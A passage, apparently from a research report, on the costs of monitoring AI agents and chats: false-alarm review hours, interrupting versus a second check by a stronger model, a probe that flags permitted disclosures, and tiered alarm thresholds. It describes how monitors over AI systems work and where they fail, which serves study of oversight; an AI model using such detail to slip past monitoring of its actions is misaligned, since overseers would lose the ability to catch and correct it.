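| Ask a person to review it | About 4,200 hours of work | Only if the lead time is longer than the wait for a reviewer |
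| Interrupt the conversation | 50,000 harmless conversations disrupted | Yes, if the alarm comes before the reply |

At five minutes each, human review of 1,000 false alarms would take about 83 hours, which a large company could easily staff. But five minutes may be too little time to review a conversation with hundreds of messages, and Gao's study did not measure the costs of human review or of blocking an agent's actions.

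Kumar and colleagues' results illustrate the difference between interrupting and checking. With a threshold chosen to flag about 10% of successful tasks, stopping at every alarm would have cut the agent's output tokens by 28%, but it would also have reduced the share of tasks completed from 80.3% to 72.3%. Abruptly ending a chat with a person in distress could do more harm than stopping a computer task.

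The researchers also had each alarm trigger a check by a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, which read the recent steps and could correct the agent or make it plan again. When they reran 70 of the failed tasks this way, the alarm went off in 38, and 23 of the 70 succeeded. They reran 46 successful tasks that the alarm had wrongly flagged, and 38 succeeded again. Chance differences between runs explain some of these changes, but a false alarm did less damage when it led to a second check than when it ended the task.

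Adding a second check doesn't always reduce false alarms. Raghav found that a probe combined with a text monitor still stopped most harmless episodes. The probe also flagged cases where the agent had permission to share the information, because it mainly detected upcoming disclosures.

A service could log conversations at a low threshold, run a second check at a higher one and interrupt only at the highest. The lowest might flag 5% of harmless conversations, while the highest might interrupt only one in 100,000 of them. By the earlier formula, setting the highest threshold with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent harmless conversations.
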